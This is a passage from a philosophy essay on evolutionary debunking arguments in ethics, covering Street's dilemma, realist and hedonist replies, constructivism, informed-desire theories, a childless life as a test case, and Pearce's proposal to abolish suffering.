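Realists can instead say that selection favoured people who recognised the truth about value, much as it favoured people who noticed predators. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Noticing predators is useful because they can kill people who overlook them, but most realists don't think moral truths can injure anyone. A simpler explanation is that people who felt they should care for their children left more descendants because they did so. The same kind of explanation also works for attitudes that many people now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse. Realists who think this tendency is mistaken can't say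 it spread because people recognised a truth about value.

Street's dilemma would apply even if the human environment had never changed, so it does not depend on evolutionary mismatch. Parental love still leads people to raise children, while a taste for sweetness can now lead them to diet soda, but the dilemma applies equally to the value people place on each. Street adds that any good scientific explanation of our values, Darwinian or not, would raise the same problem for realists.

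### How realists reply

Some realists defend the claim that selection tracked moral truth. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it fail. The claim is most plausible if goodness is a natural property with ordinary effects. If being good just meant helping a group to cooperate, for example, it would be easy to see why recognising goodness was useful. But people would still need a reason to identify goodness with cooperation rather than with, say, military strength. Street points out that they would have to rely on their existing value judgements to choose, so the dilemma returns.

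Another reply is that people discovered moral truths with an ability that evolved for other purposes. People can do astrophysics, for example, though nobody thinks selection favoured astrophysicists. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, apply this idea to the principle of universal benevolence, which tells people to count everyone's good equally. Selection is unlikely to have favoured this belief, because anyone who acted on it would sometimes sacrifice their own family for strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people reach it by reasoning, as they do advanced mathematics.

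Street had already objected that an ability to recognise moral truths would be too specialised to appear by accident, just as an eye would be too specialised to evolve as a side effect of something else. As Ben Davies (2015) explains, de Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that the ability isn't specialised, and that a general ability to reason is more likely to evolve than one that works only when its conclusions help people reproduce. Davies also objects that everyone's good might matter equally "from the point of view of the universe" because nobody's good matters at all. Reasoning may therefore support impartiality without showing that anyone's good matters.

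A third group of realists accepts that selection didn't track the truth but denies that it would be a coincidence if our evolved beliefs were true. They propose a *third factor* that explains both the beliefs and their truth. The philosopher David Enoch suggested in 2010 that this factor is the value of survival. Selection made people value what helped them survive, because those who did so were more likely to live. If survival is at least somewhat good, many of the resulting beliefs are true, even though selection didn't favor them for being true. Kahane describes a similar argument about pain by Knut Skarsaune, who adds that if pain isn't bad, our beliefs about it are wrong whether or not they evolved.

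The third-factor reply assumes that survival is good, or that pain is bad, which is the kind of belief that Street asks realists to justify. Its defenders say that we can't avoid such assumptions anywhere, since nobody can even show that eyesight is reliable without trusting some of what they have seen. That's fair, but a philosopher descended from Street's imaginary lion-like humans could use the same defence. He would assume that killing another man's children is good, note that selection led his people to believe it, and conclude that selection had given them a true belief. The reply shows how our values could be correct without an incredible coincidence, but it doesn't help us find out whether they are correct.

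### Whether experience shows that pain is bad

The principle of universal benevolence doesn't specify what is good for anyone, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer also need an account of what is good. They are *ethical hedonists*, who believe that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Ethical hedonism could be true even if psychological hedonism is false and people want many things besides pleasure.

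De Lazari-Radek and Singer reject the idea that people may favour their own families, partly because natural selection explains it so well. Kahane argues that they can't use evolution to debunk their opponents and still believe that pain is bad, because selection explains that belief at least as well. In Street's example, a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a belief, utilitarians must give up the belief that suffering is bad. They might be left with stranger ideas that selection is unlikely to have favoured, such as the view that the best life is spent in ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths.

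De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in a 2014 book, quoted in Jaquet's *Evolution and utilitarianism* (2018), that the way pain feels is enough to make people avoid it. A woman who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away whether or not she believes that pain is bad, so the belief gave our ancestors no extra reproductive advantage. The belief that incest is wrong could have given them one by restraining people who were tempted. Hedonists can then say that people believe pain is bad because they know from experience what it is like. Sinhababu develops this idea in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*. People can learn that sounds have volume by attending to their experience, and Sinhababu thinks they can learn that pleasure is good in the same reliable way.

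Jaquet finds the contrast with incest unconvincing. Most people already feel disgust at incest, so the same reasoning would show that selection didn't favour the belief that incest is wrong. A belief can also be a by-product of selection. If selection made people dislike pain, and this dislike makes them believe that pain is bad, the belief still has an origin that doesn't depend on its truth.

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith challenges the appeal to experience. He argues that if the value of pleasure is something beyond the feeling, then being directly aware of the feeling doesn't make anyone aware of its value. Kahane likewise separates knowing what pain is like from perceiving that it is bad. A hedonist could answer that the goodness of pleasure is simply the feeling, but they would need a philosophical argument to establish this, because introspection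 reveals only the feeling.

Bramble's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain* (2017) defends the hedonists by reversing the usual evolutionary story. Street and Kahane seem to assume that injuries already hurt and that selection then made animals hate the feeling. Bramble suggests that animals hated pain from the start because it really is bad, and that even simple animals could somehow respond to its badness. Selection then favoured those in which injury happened to cause pain. Bramble admits that the feeling and the hatred could have evolved together, which would debunk the belief that pain is bad. He doubts this because any feeling could then have served as the warning, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. But if the dislike were part of the feeling itself, pain would probably seem that way to any animal that felt it. Bramble also doesn't explain how the badness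 of pain could affect a simple nervous system.

Street uses pain to argue against realism in another way. Some patients say that after certain drugs or operations they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If the sensation still counts as pain, it is hard to see why the pain is bad for them. If it doesn't, then disliking a sensation is part of what makes it a pain, and its badness depends on an attitude.

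Kahane (2009) disagrees in *Pain, dislike and experience*, arguing that pain can be bad because of how it feels, even if a sensation could exist without anyone disliking it. Other realists can accept that there is no pain without dislike and still say that a pain someone hates is bad for him, even if he has sincerely convinced himself that suffering is good. Street would say that this badness still depends on an attitude, because she counts a raw feeling of dislike as an attitude. To that extent, the two sides disagree about what "realism" means, and both can say that a toothache is bad for the person who has it.

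### Value that depends on people's attitudes

Street's own solution is that value depends on people's attitudes. On one such theory, *constructivism*, a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she has one after making all her value judgements fit together and fit the facts. This state is called *reflective equilibrium*. Constructivists can easily explain why so much of what people value used to help them reproduce. Selection influenced people's starting attitudes, and what is valuable for them depends on those attitudes.

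People can still make mistakes on this view. A man who thinks that foreigners deserve less help is wrong if this doesn't fit his other judgements about fairness. But a man whose cruel values fit together perfectly isn't making a mistake. Derek Parfit described a milder and much odder case, a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. In Street's version, as Davies retells it, the man needs dental work next week, but the dentist will have no anaesthetic until Wednesday. He books the appointment for Tuesday because it is slightly more convenient. When Tuesday comes, he cares about the pain as much as anyone would, and he will probably try to change the appointment.

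De Lazari-Radek and Singer use Parfit's case to argue that people can have reasons that don't depend on their desires, and that this man had a reason to choose Wednesday. Street replied to Parfit in 2009 that the man would have no such reason if his indifference survived complete reflection. Street thinks people find this hard to accept because they imagine someone much more like themselves. Most people would probably side with Parfit, but Street can attribute their reaction to an evolved concern for their own future pain.

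The philosopher Peter Railton has another theory of this type, which Street summarises as the view that what is good for someone is what she would "desire to desire" if she had full information. In a 1986 article, Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated or that milk will be hard for him to digest. If he knew, he would want himself to want clear fluids, so on this view clear fluids are good for him.

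Railton needs the second "desire" because information alone doesn't remove evolved cravings, as in the example of the winter store. A smoker who knows all about lung cancer may still want a cigarette but also want to be rid of the craving. Someone fully informed about diet soda might be happy to go on liking it.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) also relies on what people would want after ideal reflection, but it applies the idea to all of humanity and uses it to set a task for an AI, not to define goodness. It proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, where these wishes agreed.

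### Whether reflection leads to one answer

Lonnie's case is easy because he has one aim, to feel better, and is wrong about how to achieve it. People also have evolved feelings that conflict even when they know all the facts. A mother may believe that every child's suffering matters equally and also that she should put her own child first. She can reconcile these convictions by weakening either one, and the result may depend on which she thinks about first.

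Suppose both convictions start with a strength of 5. Whenever they conflict, she follows the stronger, which gains a point while the other loses one. If she visits a refugee camp, her impartial conviction gains a point and leads 6 to 5. After two conflicts, it leads 8 to 3. She then has a daughter, which adds a point to her conviction about family, but after two more conflicts the impartial one leads 10 to 2. If her daughter is born before the visit, the same rule puts family ahead 10 to 2. The same experiences in a different order leave her with opposite priorities. Nobody knows whether people's values change in this way, but the idea of careful reflection doesn't rule it out.

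Reflection did not lead the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick to a single answer. He concluded that it is equally rational to pursue one's own good and to pursue everyone's, and he despaired of finding a way to choose between them. Singer and de Lazari-Radek try to break this tie by debunking egoism. Their *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016) discusses Roger Crisp's objection that selection would favour concern for relatives rather than either principle. They accept that selection wouldn't produce pure egoism, but say that looking after oneself usually helps a person reproduce, whereas making sacrifices for strangers seldom does. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) examines the assumptions about evolution and personal identity behind egoism, and finds egoism more vulnerable than the utilitarian position.

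People may agree on a great deal even if reflection leads them to different answers. Hardly anyone with full information would want a lifelong toothache. But the more their wishes differ, the less Yudkowsky's AI could do. Constructivists would have to accept that different things are good for different people, or that a person's values sometimes leave a question open. Realists can say that one answer is correct even if reflection doesn't lead everyone to it, but they then need to explain how anyone could know which answer is correct.

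### A contented life without children

Suppose a woman of seventy decided early on to have no children, has enjoyed her work and her friends, and has no regrets. None of these theories treats her lack of descendants as in itself a loss to her. Even Foot's theory of natural goodness allows people to choose childlessness. The theories differ over what would show that she has missed something, and over when people should change their feelings.

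| Theory | She has missed something if | People should change a feeling if |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | children would have given her a more pleasant life | the change increases pleasure or reduces pain overall |
| Realism about several goods | raising a child is valuable in a way her other activities were not | the new feeling is a better response to what is valuable |
| Constructivism | her own values, made consistent, support having had children | their own values, made consistent, support the change |
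| Informed desire | with full information, she would have wanted herself to want them | with full information, they would want the new feeling |

Hedonists would need to know how happy she would have been as a mother. Singer and de Lazari-Radek say that having children has greatly enriched their own lives, but they call the research on whether parents are happier inconclusive. They cite Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone (2014), who found that American parents with children at home had both more joy and more stress in their daily lives than other adults. An average wouldn't show how happy this woman would have been, and though she is contented, she might have been happier still. But if people adapt to success as completely as they do in Rayo and Becker's model, most major choices make little lasting difference to how happy they are, and she is unlikely to have missed much happiness.

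The theory of informed desire has a different problem, which the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses in *Transformative Experience* (2014). To be fully informed, a woman without children would have to know what it is like to love her own child. Perhaps she could learn this only by having one, and by then she would want different things. As a mother, she might be unable to imagine wishing her son away, yet without children she might be just as glad of her freedom. Railton's theory partly answers this, because it concerns what the informed woman would want for herself as she actually is. She might understand parental love perfectly and still not recommend it to someone with her temperament and plans.

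Constructivists would look at why she decided against children. They would say she made a mistake by her own standards if she always wanted a family and wrongly believed she would be a bad mother, but not if she never valued parenthood and still wouldn't after reflection. A realist could insist that raising a child is a great good whatever she thinks of it. But parents miss some goods too, so it wouldn't follow that her life was worse than theirs.

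All of this would hold even if contraception hadn't separated her desire for sex from reproduction, the effect it was selected for. If she had been born in 1700 and had six children because she couldn't prevent them, her desires would have led to reproduction much as her ancestors' did, and we would still have to ask whether that life was good for her.

### Redesigning feelings

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce argues that suffering exists because it helped genes to spread, and that biotechnology should eventually abolish it in all animals that can feel. He proposes "gradients" of well-being, in which the worst moments are still pleasant but less so than the best. He wants to keep these differences because people who felt the same about everything would have no reason to avoid danger.

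Some simple arithmetic shows what this would require. Suppose that feelings now range from −10 to +10 and that a treatment turns each feeling *f* into

7.5 + f/4.

Agony becomes +5, a neutral moment becomes +7.5 and the greatest joy stays at +10. The treated person still ranks everything in the same order, but the differences are a quarter as large. If she can't notice a difference of less than 1, two options that used to differ by 2 now differ by 0.5, and she will choose between them more or less at random, as people do in Rayo and Becker's model. Adding 15 to every feeling instead would preserve the differences, but her brain would have to produce pleasures of up to +25. If the range stayed compressed, the treatment would have to make her more sensitive to small differences. Since wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems, it might also be possible to increase her pleasure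 without changing her motivation.

There is some evidence that people can live well with very little suffering. In 2019, Abdella Habib and colleagues described a Scottish woman, later named Jo Cameron, who has rare genetic variants and feels almost no pain, anxiety or fear. She has had a family and a career and is unusually cheerful, but she has often cut or burned herself without noticing at first. Her life suggests that much ordinary suffering is unnecessary, though one person can't show what would happen if everyone were like her. Pain protects other people from injury, so they would need a painless warning to replace it.

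If the treatment worked safely, hedonists would have strong reasons to support it. But a widow may not want to feel cheerful at her husband's funeral, because she thinks his death calls for grief. A realist could agree that grief is the right response to a real loss. For constructivists, it depends on whether she would still hold that belief after reflection, and she may not once she learns how grief evolved.

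Theories based on attitudes face a problem because a treatment can also change the attitudes that people use to judge it. Someone could take a pill that made him want only to count blades of grass and made him certain he had chosen well. His approval afterwards would be poor evidence that the pill was good for him. What he would have wanted beforehand, if he had fully understood the effects, is better evidence. By that test, a patient who takes semaglutide because she is tired of her cravings has a good case for changing her appetite. The case for a treatment that would change nearly everything she cares about is much less clear, since few of her present desires would remain to be satisfied.

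Pearce's argument also doesn't depend on whether a feeling is out of date. The pain of a broken leg may still do what it evolved to do, but Pearce would like to replace it anyway. A taste for sweetness can be out of date yet harmless to someone who drinks diet soda. Restoring a feeling's link with fitness doesn't seem enough to make a change worthwhile. Hardly anyone would take a drug that made them long for ten children just to restore that link, though some might take it because they would love having a large family.
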